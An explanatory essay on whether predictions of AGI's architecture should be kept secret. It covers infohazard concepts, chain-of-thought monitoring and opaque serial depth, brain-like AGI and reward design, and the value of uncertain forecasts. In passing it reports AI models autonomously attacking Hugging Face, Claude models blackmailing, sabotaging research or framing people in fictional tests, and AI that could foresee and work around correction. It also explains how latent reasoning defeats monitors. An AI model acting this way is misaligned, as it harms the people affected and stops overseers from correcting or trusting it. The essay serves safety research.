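# Should Predictions of How AGI Will Be Built Be Kept Secret?

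## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Several companies are trying to build one. AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Some alignment researchers try to forecast what parts AGI will have, what its developers will train it to do, and how it will reason. A good forecast could help them decide which safety techniques to work on, but it could also show other people how to build AGI. Some researchers therefore keep their forecasts secret, while others think this secrecy does more harm than good.

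### Two forum threads

Most of the direct argument is in threads on LessWrong, a discussion site where alignment researchers publish much of their informal work. On October 16, 2021, a user named Ozyrus posted a question titled "Memetic hazards of AGI architecture posts", which drew twelve comments (GreaterWrong, 2021). Ozyrus was drafting a post about a design that combined existing AI techniques and that a team could perhaps build in three to five years, or sooner with serious effort. The design might well not work, but Ozyrus asked whether people should treat a description of such a combination as a hazard if it did lead to AGI, and what its discoverer should do. Ozyrus leaned towards talking privately to people in AI safety, who could check the design and start working out how to align it. Ozyrus thought this would be much easier than aligning a system of unknown form.

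One commenter had decided to keep quiet about what present systems lack because they thought sharing such thoughts was "all downside". Another told Ozyrus that anyone who cannot build the system is not at the top of the field, so the design is probably wrong and the post harmless. One reply to this was that nobody has a reason to publish a design they think is almost certainly wrong. That seems right, so the question is worth arguing about only when the author thinks the design has a real chance of being right.

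A 2023 thread began with a smaller worry, that a convincing explanation of why more ambitious tasks call for more "agentic" systems (ones that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision) might lead developers to try for such systems earlier. The thread's author wanted to include a clear explanation in an essay for a contest on the future of AI run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The author expected little harm, because developers pay more attention to successful experiments than to abstract ideas, and somebody else would probably run a similar experiment within a couple of months anyway. The author favoured speaking plainly because people worried about AI risk would gain a lot from knowing how things were likely to go.

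One commenter then said that estimating the architecture of future AGI also seemed to count as an "infohazard", although knowing the architecture could be very useful for working out how to align the AGI. Another participant thought that better theories of how developers will build AGI would help both alignment researchers and the people racing to build it, and found it hard to guess which group they would help more.

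### What "architecture" covers

An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more capable, whatever its effect on safety. Some work is both. For example, a better way of training a model to follow instructions makes the model easier to control and a better product.

"Architecture" has a narrow sense and a wide one. Machine-learning engineers usually mean the wiring of a neural network, the layered web of adjustable numbers behind nearly all present AI. In the debate about AGI, the word covers the main design facts of the whole system: its components and how they connect, what its developers train it to do, how it reasons, and whether it keeps learning. The forum post *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* uses the narrow sense. It supposes, for the sake of argument, that human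 intelligence comes from a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep neural networks, and adds that a different "neural network architecture" would not be different enough. In the wide sense, a new kind of learning algorithm is itself a very large difference in architecture. An architecture prediction is a claim about which architecture, in the wide sense, the first AGI will have.

A paradigm is broader than an architecture: it is a family of architectures along with the ways of training them. For example, large language models that developers train further by reinforcement learning (rewarding the outputs that succeed) form one paradigm, which includes many architectures. Someone can therefore predict the paradigm of the first AGI correctly but get nearly everything else about how it is built wrong.

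A training method is the procedure that sets the numbers inside a network. The goal of training, such as predicting the next word or completing a task, counts as part of the architecture here because it shapes what the finished system tries to do. The order of the data and the size of each adjustment usually do not count.

The architecture can also include the surrounding software, the ordinary code that calls the model. A language-model agent, for example, runs a language model in a loop with goals, memory and tools so that it can act over many steps. If the same model also answers questions in a chat window, its network is identical in both places, but the architecture of the whole system differs. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about current AI and still disagree over whether "the architecture of AGI" already exists, if one means the network and the other means the network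 plus the software around it.

### How much a prediction gives away

Architecture predictions range from a sentence many people could have written to instructions a company could follow. Four levels of detail cover most of this range.

| Level of detail | What the prediction states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broad class | The family of systems to which AGI will belong | AGI will be brain-like: it will use learning principles similar to those of the human brain |
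| Key design facts | The system's objective, whether it reasons in words, whether it keeps learning | AGI will reason without writing its steps down, and will go on learning after release |
| Missing component | The part that present systems lack | A language model will become AGI once it has a memory that can permanently store new skills |
| Working recipe | Everything that a competent team needs | The network design, data, code and training settings |

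Journals openly publish claims about the broad class. *The AI Race*, a paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, argues that architectures based on neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, drawing on a review of game-playing programs, generators of art and deepfakes, and chat assistants. This is a negative prediction, since it rejects one family of architectures without choosing among the others. The paper treats work from 2023 as recent, so it is more useful as an example of such a claim than as a guide to what neural networks can do now.

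The key design facts include whether an AGI uses latent reasoning and whether it keeps learning. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, their chain of thought, before they answer. In latent reasoning, the model does this work in its internal numbers and leaves no text record of it. A system that keeps learning may come to behave differently after its developers have finished testing it. A prediction at this level is only that the first AGI will have these features, and it need not include how to make them work.

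A prediction about what component is missing is more specific. *AI Architecture*, an essay on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, holds that many people have plausible ideas for modifications that might move language models towards AGI, and that the open question is how fast such innovations will arrive. The 2021 commenter who kept quiet about what current AI lacks was withholding a prediction of this kind. Ozyrus's draft apparently went further by proposing a particular combination of existing techniques, but it was still a sketch rather than a working recipe.

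Other things equal, the predictions that would help a builder most are also the most likely to be wrong, because they are the most detailed. A recipe implies a claim about a broad class, so it cannot be more likely to be right than that claim alone. If a forecaster is 60 per cent sure of the class and, assuming that is right, 30 per cent sure of a particular missing component, the forecaster should be only 18 per cent sure of both (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18).

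### True information that does harm

"Infohazard" is short for "information hazard", a term from philosophy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that comes from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Because the definition covers only true information, a wrong architecture prediction is not an infohazard, even if it wastes years of somebody's work. However, an author deciding whether to publish a prediction does not yet know whether it is correct.

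Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* defines an infohazard as a risk, so information can be hazardous even if no harm ever follows. The discussion beneath it adds that the risk is of some harm, not necessarily of harm on balance. Someone can therefore consistently call a prediction an infohazard and still want it published. Where there is no specific reason to expect harm, Convergence Analysis prefers the weaker phrase "potential information hazard", and thinks it unhelpful to apply the stronger label to, for instance, all biological research. The same restraint seems sensible for remarks about the design of AI.

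Bostrom distinguishes hazards partly by the form in which the information travels, and three of those forms fit the levels of detail fairly well.

A data hazard is a risk posed by specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. A working recipe for AGI would pose this kind of risk.

An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without detailed instructions. In Bostrom's example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. A correct claim about the missing component is an idea hazard because readers learn what to build, even though they still have to do the engineering.

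An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a powerful idea that is already public. This helps people searching among countless possibilities by telling them which few are worth trying. Predictions of the broad class pose this kind of hazard, and predictions of key design facts mostly do too. Researchers have discussed brain-like learning and latent reasoning openly for years, so a correct prediction adds only the information that a particular one of these options will win.

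The boundaries between these categories are vague and depend on the reader. A company with thousands of engineers might get as much from a well-chosen idea as a small group would from a full recipe. Bostrom warns that trying to conceal an idea can also be risky, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable.

In the same paper, "artificial intelligence hazard" means the danger from a program's own cognitive sophistication. The danger from a description of how to build such a program fits better under what Bostrom calls a development hazard, in which progress in some field of knowledge gives people new abilities that have bad consequences, regardless of who is competing with whom. Bostrom's main illustration is physics, where basic research on quantum and particle theory laid the foundations for the atomic bomb. If the fear is only that a particular rival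 will get ahead, Bostrom's categories of enemy hazard and competitiveness hazard fit better.

In all these cases the harm falls mainly on people other than the one who learns the information. A correct prediction about AGI may benefit its reader, for example by helping them start a profitable company, while the risk spreads to everybody. A spoiler for a novel, by contrast, hurts whoever reads it. LessWrong users who wanted to keep "infohazard" for information that harms the person who learns it looked for a separate word for the other kind. They tried "sociohazard" and "outfohazard", and some of them settled on "exfohazard". A commenter on the post *publishing alignment research and exfohazards* explains it as "information that should not be leaked" and wants more people to know the concept, because seemingly trivial breakthroughs have advanced AI capabilities in the past. Other users dislike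 having a handy term for information that someone wants suppressed, since people could also use it to hide misconduct.

None of these definitions implies that hazardous information should be kept secret. LessWrong's reference page *Information Hazards* notes that controlling information too tightly can also be dangerous. Bostrom declines to weigh the harms of information against its benefits, and thinks the best response to an infohazard is often to ignore it. Other responses he lists are putting less effort into discovering the information and, when the danger comes from partial knowledge, providing more information.

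### The two arguments

One argument for publishing predictions of AGI's architecture is that alignment researchers already rely on such a prediction. Tan, drawing on conversations in the alignment team at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describes the leading companies' implicit plan as a rush towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, starting from "something like current models". Much of the companies' alignment training therefore tries to shape how such models generalise. If AGI had a very different architecture, some of this work might not carry over, so an early warning would be useful. The argument for secrecy is that people trying to build AGI could read the same warning and use it.

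A person can consistently accept every premise of both arguments, and then has to weigh the gain in safety against the loss of time. Both arguments also depend on the prediction being right, so doubts about forecasting weaken both, though not necessarily equally.

The argument for disclosure has three premises:

1. Which alignment methods work depends on the architecture of the system. If one method worked on every design, researchers could do without the forecast.
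2. Researchers can predict the architecture of the first AGI well enough, and early enough, to tell the more promising methods from the less promising.
3. Early knowledge changes what researchers do. It is worth nothing if they would have chosen the same projects without it.

If all three hold, publishing a good prediction makes a safe AGI more likely.

The argument for secrecy also has three:

4. A correct prediction helps somebody build AGI sooner.
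5. The speed-up is not negligible. A gain of a few days, on an idea that several laboratories were about to try, would hardly matter.
6. Lost time costs safety, because alignment researchers would have used it to develop or test methods that the system needs.

If these hold, publishing a correct prediction makes it more likely that the first AGI will be unsafe.

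## How the right alignment method depends on the way a system is built

A forecast of AGI's architecture can guide alignment research only if some methods work on one design and fail on another. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compared seven well-known techniques and found that they require systems to be built in different ways.

Four of the seven methods fit the way companies build language models now. A model gains most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict huge amounts of text, and developers adjust its behaviour afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. A variant replaces the raters with an AI that applies written rules. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. The fourth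 method is a group of techniques from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, that change a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal representations.

Debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, assumes that a system acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process. So does iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result. The remaining technique, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not act. Its long-term version needs a different training procedure from the start. Dung and Mai think it would take substantial experiments to learn whether the idea also works in the current pipeline.

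This comparison shows which methods researchers could try on which systems. To choose among those methods, they also need to know why a feature of a system's design helps or hurts a method. The reasons are fairly clear in some cases.

| Design fact | Methods it favours | Methods it weakens or removes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning has to pass through written text | Monitors that read the chain of thought | None in particular | The text contains information the system needs for its next steps |
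| Long reasoning happens in internal numbers | Tools that detect or translate internal states; monitoring of actions | Reading the chain of thought | The reasoning leaves no text record |
| Abilities come mostly from imitating human text | Training on documents and examples of good conduct | None in particular | The system already has human concepts and characters to draw on |
| Abilities come mostly from pursuing reward | Design of the reward function | Methods that rely on imitation | The system's goals grow out of what its makers reward |
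| The system keeps learning after release | Repeated audits; control over what drives the learning | Testing once before release | The system in use differs from the one the developers tested |

### Reasoning in words or in internal numbers

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes text through a fixed stack of layers. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and information moves only upwards through the stack while it computes each token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations, explains that this matters for safety because a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only as a written token. So when a task needs more sequential steps than the stack allows, the model has to write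 some of them down.

A monitor, usually another AI model, can read those steps and flag signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this as potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and final outputs. Reading the steps also helps investigators explain incidents afterwards. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, 2026).

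Models also write down reasoning when they do not need to, but further training could remove this habit. Only the need to write reasoning down comes from the architecture. This need ensures that some of the information a model uses is in the text, but not that people can understand it. They usually can, because the model learned to write from human text. Korbak and colleagues add that a harmful act may require little reasoning, in which case the model can act without writing any reasoning down.

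How much thinking a system can do between two written tokens depends on its design. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this by breaking a network's computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of these operations that must run one after another between two points that people can read, such as tokens. Operations that can run in parallel don't add to the depth, so adding four numbers takes only two steps, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. A toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound ranges from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to 11,662 for the one with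 27 billion.

The table shows how depth grows in four designs, leaving out constant factors. L is the number of layers, D is the size of the network's internal representation of each token, and T is the number of tokens. The formula for latent reasoning comes from Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, and the others from Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
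|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which hands an internal state on from each token to the next | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought, which feeds internal states back in place of tokens | Number of latent steps × depth of one pass through the network |
| Lasting memory in a form people cannot read | No limit |

In a transformer, the length of the text has little effect on the bound. Doubling the length adds only 20 steps for the largest Gemma 3 model. In a recurrent network, doubling the length of a long text nearly doubles the depth, and the network can do all of that extra computation without writing any of it out.

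These figures depend heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that refines a passage over many rounds instead of writing it token by token. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that it has 28.6 times the opaque serial depth of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people cannot read the intermediate rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can.

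*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a fixed standard. Roughly, a step counts as readable if it produces tokens whose meaning the model first learned from human material. Anyone who knows the architecture, the training recipe and the way a company will run the model can then work out the model's opaque serial depth before training begins. A correct architecture prediction at the level of key design facts would supply much of this information, so researchers could use it to judge years ahead how far they can rely on the chain of thought. The measure deliberately ignores ordinary later training, which can also make the text harder to understand.

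GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how hard it is to separate these two influences. Kahn reports that part of the model is a looped transformer, which runs data through the same layers several times before it writes a token. A network of 48 layers that loops four times runs as many layers in sequence as an ordinary network of 192 layers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a statement by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of the much older GPT-4's. Pachocki attributed the worsening trend in monitorability to causes other than architecture. Redwood Research calls the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth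 being a significant part of it.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, studied looping in small open models. When they raised the number of loops from four to eight, monitorability under stress tests fell on three of eight tasks and stayed fairly stable on the other five. Yet looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. This suggests that monitorability depends on the amount of unwritten computation, whether it comes from loops or extra layers. Looping could still lead to much deeper models, because developers may be able to add loops without adding layers. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further.

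If AGI reasons in latent form, researchers will need other tools. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) reviews several. Probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal states, detected misaligned reasoning in one latent-reasoning model even though its output looked fine. Other tools translate internal states back into text, but so far they recover only part of the reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning, all else equal, until interpretability gives similar insight into how a model reasons.

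Training models specifically to be monitorable can also help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that this worked both on models whose reasoning had become hard to monitor and on models without that problem. It is less clear how well the gains hold up after further training, or as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Even a clearly written chain of thought doesn't help a monitor if it adds no information beyond the prompt.

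Outsiders can seldom check any of this on commercial models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish some evidence on how legible their models' reasoning is, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that they define and measure legibility differently. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish enough about their architectures for outside scientists to judge whether a model could do much more complex reasoning in latent form. People who work on monitoring are already asking for design facts because they need them to judge whether their method works.

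### Brain-like AGI and its reward function

A bigger change of design would call for a different research programme, not just a different monitor. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, works on the possibility that AGI will learn and think much as the human brain does. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system, which includes the cortex, starts from scratch and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and evolution fixed most of its workings in advance. It supplies the rewards, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. The learning system comes to favour the thoughts and plans that lead to reward.

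On this view, every human desire, including compassion and the wish for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the steering system. Byrnes argues that learning alone could not produce such desires. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, will make random moves forever if its reward is always zero, and it will not begin to care about anything. Neuroscientists have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate aggression, and others that orchestrate parenting. Byrnes expects the same to be true of people.

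The builders of a brain-like AGI would have to write the steering system themselves. Their source code would include a reward function, the rule that scores how well things are going, and they could choose any function they liked. Byrnes expects the wrong one to make the AGI callously indifferent to human welfare, and nobody yet knows what the right one would be. Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied how to maximise a given reward far more than what the reward ought to be. Byrnes now lists reward-function design as a separate research programme and rates its priority four stars out of five.

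The same design would make several methods for aligning language models less effective. Byrnes thinks language models follow instructions in a common-sense way because most of their ability comes from imitating human text, a benefit that a brain-like AGI would not have. Its developers could raise it in a carefully chosen training environment, but it would keep learning in the real world. Byrnes compares this to children who grow up, move to a distant city and find that different habits suit them better. In the long run, the AGI's behaviour would depend on its reward function and the world it lived in, and very little on its upbringing.

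Interpretability would also be difficult, because the AGI's model of the world might have millions of unlabelled entries that would keep changing as it learned. A company that repeatedly paused its system to inspect them could lose out to a less careful competitor. Developers of reinforcement-learning agents now train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward if they dislike the result. Byrnes expects this trial and error to fail once an AI plans well enough to foresee the correction and work around it.

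Many evolutionary psychologists and some computational cognitive scientists reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. The alignment argument doesn't depend on whether they are right about the brain, only on engineers building a system of this kind. The contrast with language models is also less sharp than it was because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, developers of reasoning models now rely heavily on rewarding correct results. The more of a model's ability comes from reward, the more Byrnes's worry applies to it.

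Byrnes has also applied this analysis to someone else's design. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which describes an architecture with a world model, a component that chooses actions and a component that scores predicted outcomes. The scoring component has a fixed part, written by hand, and a part that learns. In a 2023 forum post Byrnes argued that LeCun had not explained how to write the fixed part so that the system would care about people. No one had built the system, but the published design was detailed enough for Byrnes to identify which component contained the unsolved problem, which he could not have done from a forecast that AGI would be "autonomous" or "based on neural networks".

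### Google DeepMind's assumption that the paradigm will continue

Google DeepMind has built its safety plan around the kind of system it already makes. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) concentrate on large general-purpose models that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour safety measures that developers could use at short notice and easily add to the current pipeline. Other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but nobody knows whether they will be ready in time.

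This choice helps the plan a great deal because developers can try amplified oversight, one of the plan's main elements, on today's models. In amplified oversight, AI systems help people judge work that they could not judge alone, and developers can then use those judgments in training. Shah and colleagues also assume that abilities will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that is right, a flaw in a method should show up on some intermediate model while there is still time to fix it. A change of paradigm might make these tests less useful, because success on the old kind of system would be weaker evidence that a method works on the new one.

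In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Filan asked Albanie, a co-author of the plan, how much the assumption covers. Albanie said it is quite loose and covers more or less any system that gains its abilities from learning and search and improves with more computing power. Replacing transformers would not violate it, and even evolutionary search, which needs no gradient descent, could fit, but uploaded human brains would not. Filan remarked that a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more lines of research, and Albanie agreed.

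Filan then asked about an ideally rational agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Albanie said that parts of the plan would need "pretty heavy revisiting", because amplified oversight depends on an assumption about how developers train the model. Filan suggested that such an agent could treat the overseers' judgments as evidence about what it should want, and Albanie agreed that much of the idea might carry over. Engineers would probably have to rebuild the methods that turn oversight into training to suit the new system.

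Because the assumption is so loose, it could be correct and justify the whole research programme without showing which of its methods will last. A model could learn by gradient descent and reason entirely in latent form, and it would still belong to the current paradigm, as DeepMind assumes. But DeepMind's monitors would have no chain of thought to read. The plan also leaves goal drift, a change in a system's goals over time, to future work. That problem would be urgent in a system like the one Byrnes describes, which never stops learning.

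DeepMind's second line of defence is more robust because it treats the AI as an untrusted insider and limits what it can reach, whatever is going on inside the network. Dung and Mai explain why several lines of defence help. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. But if they always fail under the same conditions, the risk stays at one in ten. A change of architecture is one such condition when many of the safeguards were made for the same pipeline. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case circumstances change.

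### The case that training data matters more

Some researchers hold that a system's alignment comes mostly from its training data and has little to do with its architecture. If so, even a correct forecast of the architecture would be of little use to them. Experiments at Anthropic strongly support this view. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional tests in which a Claude model faces an ethical dilemma and has an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The main comparison varied the training data for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.

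Without the extra training, the model misbehaved in 22 per cent of tests. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, and the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with a larger set of around 85 million tokens it fell to about 1 per cent. They then used quite different conversations, in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, and 3 million tokens of these worked as well as the 85 million.

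The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

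They think Claude 4 misbehaved mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In the tests, where it acted through software tools, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this explanation, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

These effects are large, and none came from changing the architecture. But an experiment that holds the architecture fixed cannot show that architecture matters less than data. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation also depends on how the model was built. Stories about good AIs can improve a model that learned from text how various characters behave, but a brain-like AGI might read the same stories and learn exactly what people want from an AI without coming to want it itself.

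The results also show that training data can have a narrow effect. Training on close copies of the tests improved scores on those tests but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero this way, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If good behaviour does not reliably carry over between situations in the same model, there is little reason to expect the same data to produce it in a very different architecture.

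### Methods meant to suit any architecture

Researchers also wouldn't need a forecast if they had methods that worked on every design. The mathematical theory of agents, often called agent foundations, aims at something like this by studying what must be true of any system that pursues goals, whatever its parts are. One idea of this general kind is instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and freedom from interference. Byrnes explains it without reference to layers, tokens or training data. He traces it to preferences about how the world will be weeks or months from now, because a system with such preferences has time to benefit from keeping its options open.

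With a theory like this, researchers can identify a danger in advance on any architecture, but they usually need to know more about the system to remove it. Even if theorists could specify exactly which preferences would make an agent safe to shut down, engineers would still have to give a real system those preferences, and the method would differ between a language model and a brain-like AGI. Byrnes also expects that if builders avoided preferences about the distant future altogether, the resulting AGI would achieve so little that bolder companies would outcompete them.

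In practice, restrictions on what a system can access depend less on how the system is built. A locked account stays locked whether or not the AI reasons in words. These restrictions limit the damage a misaligned system can do, but they don't align it.

### What present systems can show about AGI

Much of the evidence so far comes from language models, and some researchers doubt that it applies to AGI. Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argues that the classic worries concern systems that can model the world and plan in it as people do. On this view, studies that find no hidden plotting in language models show only that language models are not such systems. Ruthenis thinks the same properties that make them safe prevent them from being generally intelligent. This counts against the training-data objection, because success with Claude would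 reveal little about AGI. It also poses a problem for general theories of agents, because for now researchers could test them properly only on humans.

Ruthenis mainly fears that a developer will remove some limitation with a small change to the architecture and not notice that an argument for the system's safety depended on that limitation. The developer would still think of the new system as just a language model with a minor adjustment. If this fear is justified, researchers need to know which design facts each safety argument relies on and when those facts are about to change.

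One commenter called the claim of "nearly no data" overstated and thought that careful experiments on present models could reveal a good deal. This commenter put the chance that AI will be able to automate research and development while still having to write down any serious planning at about 15 per cent, and another thought it much higher. If AI does still have to write down its plans at that point, reading the chain of thought would work on very powerful systems. A third commenter expected the need for written reasoning to end at about the time AGI arrived. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate and that current training shows something about how optimisation shapes a system, but maintained that AGI need not share the limits of present AIs.

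Ruthenis also predicted that language models would not develop agency at any scale as long as the training setup stayed the same. That looks doubtful after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Ruthenis could reply that the training setup has changed, because developers have added a lot of reinforcement learning since 2023. Either way, current systems do some of the things the classic worries were about, and researchers can study how they come to do them. What researchers learn should apply to an AGI that also starts from human text and reasons in words, but Ruthenis's objection still mostly applies to a brain-like AGI.

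## What an uncertain prediction is worth to alignment research

Alignment methods depend on architecture, so researchers would like to know how the first AGI will be built before they choose a method. In practice they can only get forecasts, which may be wrong. Decision theorists measure a forecast's worth by its value of information, which is how much better, on average, the best decision is with the forecast than without it.

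### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the first AGI will have architecture A and a 30% chance that it will have architecture B. Researchers have the people and time to develop only one alignment method. A method designed for the architecture the AGI actually has will succeed 40% of the time, and a method designed for the other architecture will always fail.

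Without a forecast, researchers should back A's method, which gives them a 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.28 chance of success. B's method would give them only 0.12. If a perfect forecaster told them the architecture, they would always develop the matching method, and their chance would be 0.40. Perfect information is therefore worth 12 percentage points.

Suppose the forecaster names the true architecture 80 per cent of the time, whichever it is. Researchers who follow the forecast then have a 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 chance of success, a gain of 4 percentage points.

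Researchers should follow the forecast even when it is B, which they had thought unlikely. The forecaster names B correctly with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and wrongly with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the chance that B is true when the forecaster names it is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63 per cent. A forecaster who was right only 70 per cent of the time would be useless, because researchers could do as well by always assuming A.

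Next, add a neutral method that succeeds with a chance of 0.35 under either architecture. Without a forecast, researchers now choose the neutral method. The forecaster is still right 80 per cent of the time, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. The forecaster names A with probability 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. A is then true with a chance of 0.56 / 0.62, about 90 per cent, so A's method succeeds with a chance of 0.361. This is slightly better than 0.35, and researchers switch to A's method.
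2. The forecaster names B with probability 0.38. B's method would succeed with a chance of only 0.253, so researchers stay with the neutral method.
3. The overall chance of success is 0.62 × 0.361 + 0.38 × 0.35 = 0.357.

| Methods available | No forecast | Forecaster right 80% of the time | Perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's and B's only | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| A's, B's and the neutral one | 0.35 | 0.357 | 0.40 |

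The same forecaster now adds only 0.7 points instead of 4. The value of a forecast depends on its accuracy and on what researchers would do without it, so a good fallback can remove most of that value. With the neutral method available, a forecaster has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time to be of any use. A prediction of B would change the plan only if the forecaster were right more than about 94 per cent of the time.

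No known alignment method is as neutral as the one in the example, but researchers can also split their effort between A and B. If the first half of the work on a method yields most of the benefit, splitting also provides a fallback. For instance, if half the usual effort gave each method a 0.35 chance of success, the results would be the same as in the table's bottom row.

### How soon a new paradigm might arrive

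It is doubtful that anyone can forecast AGI's architecture with 80 per cent accuracy. An easier question is whether the current paradigm will last until AGI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, addressed this question in May 2026 in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a reply to people who argue that AGI must be far away because language models can never become AGI.

Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Transformers appeared in 2017, nine years before his forecast, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years. He dates modern deep learning, which trains networks of many layers, to 2010, so he expects the next advance on that scale in about sixteen years. He also gives a 25 per cent chance that the wait will be much shorter, at three years for an advance like the transformer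 and five for one like deep learning.

These figures fit the formula t / (T + t), which gives the chance of another advance within t years if the last one came T years ago. With T = 9, the chance is 3/12 for three years and 9/18 for nine. The formula also gives a 25 per cent chance that the wait will be longer than 27 years, so the estimate is much less precise than "nine years" sounds.

Alexander thinks the gaps stay roughly constant because fields attract more researchers over time. This offsets the tendency to make the easiest discoveries first, which would otherwise lengthen the gaps. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI may soon help them, so he thinks progress will be faster than the rule predicts. He also doesn't expect a long delay between the discovery of a paradigm and its full use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most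 of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power.

The estimate is still weak evidence. Each of its two figures rests on a single gap, and the result depends on which advances Alexander counts as large. His list of landmarks also includes chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024, and counting that as a new paradigm would give a wait of only two years. The rule would have done badly in the past. The landmark before deep learning on his list is the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network, in 1967. At the end of 2009, the rule would have given a typical wait of 42 more years and a chance of about 2 per cent that the next landmark would come within a year, as deep learning did.

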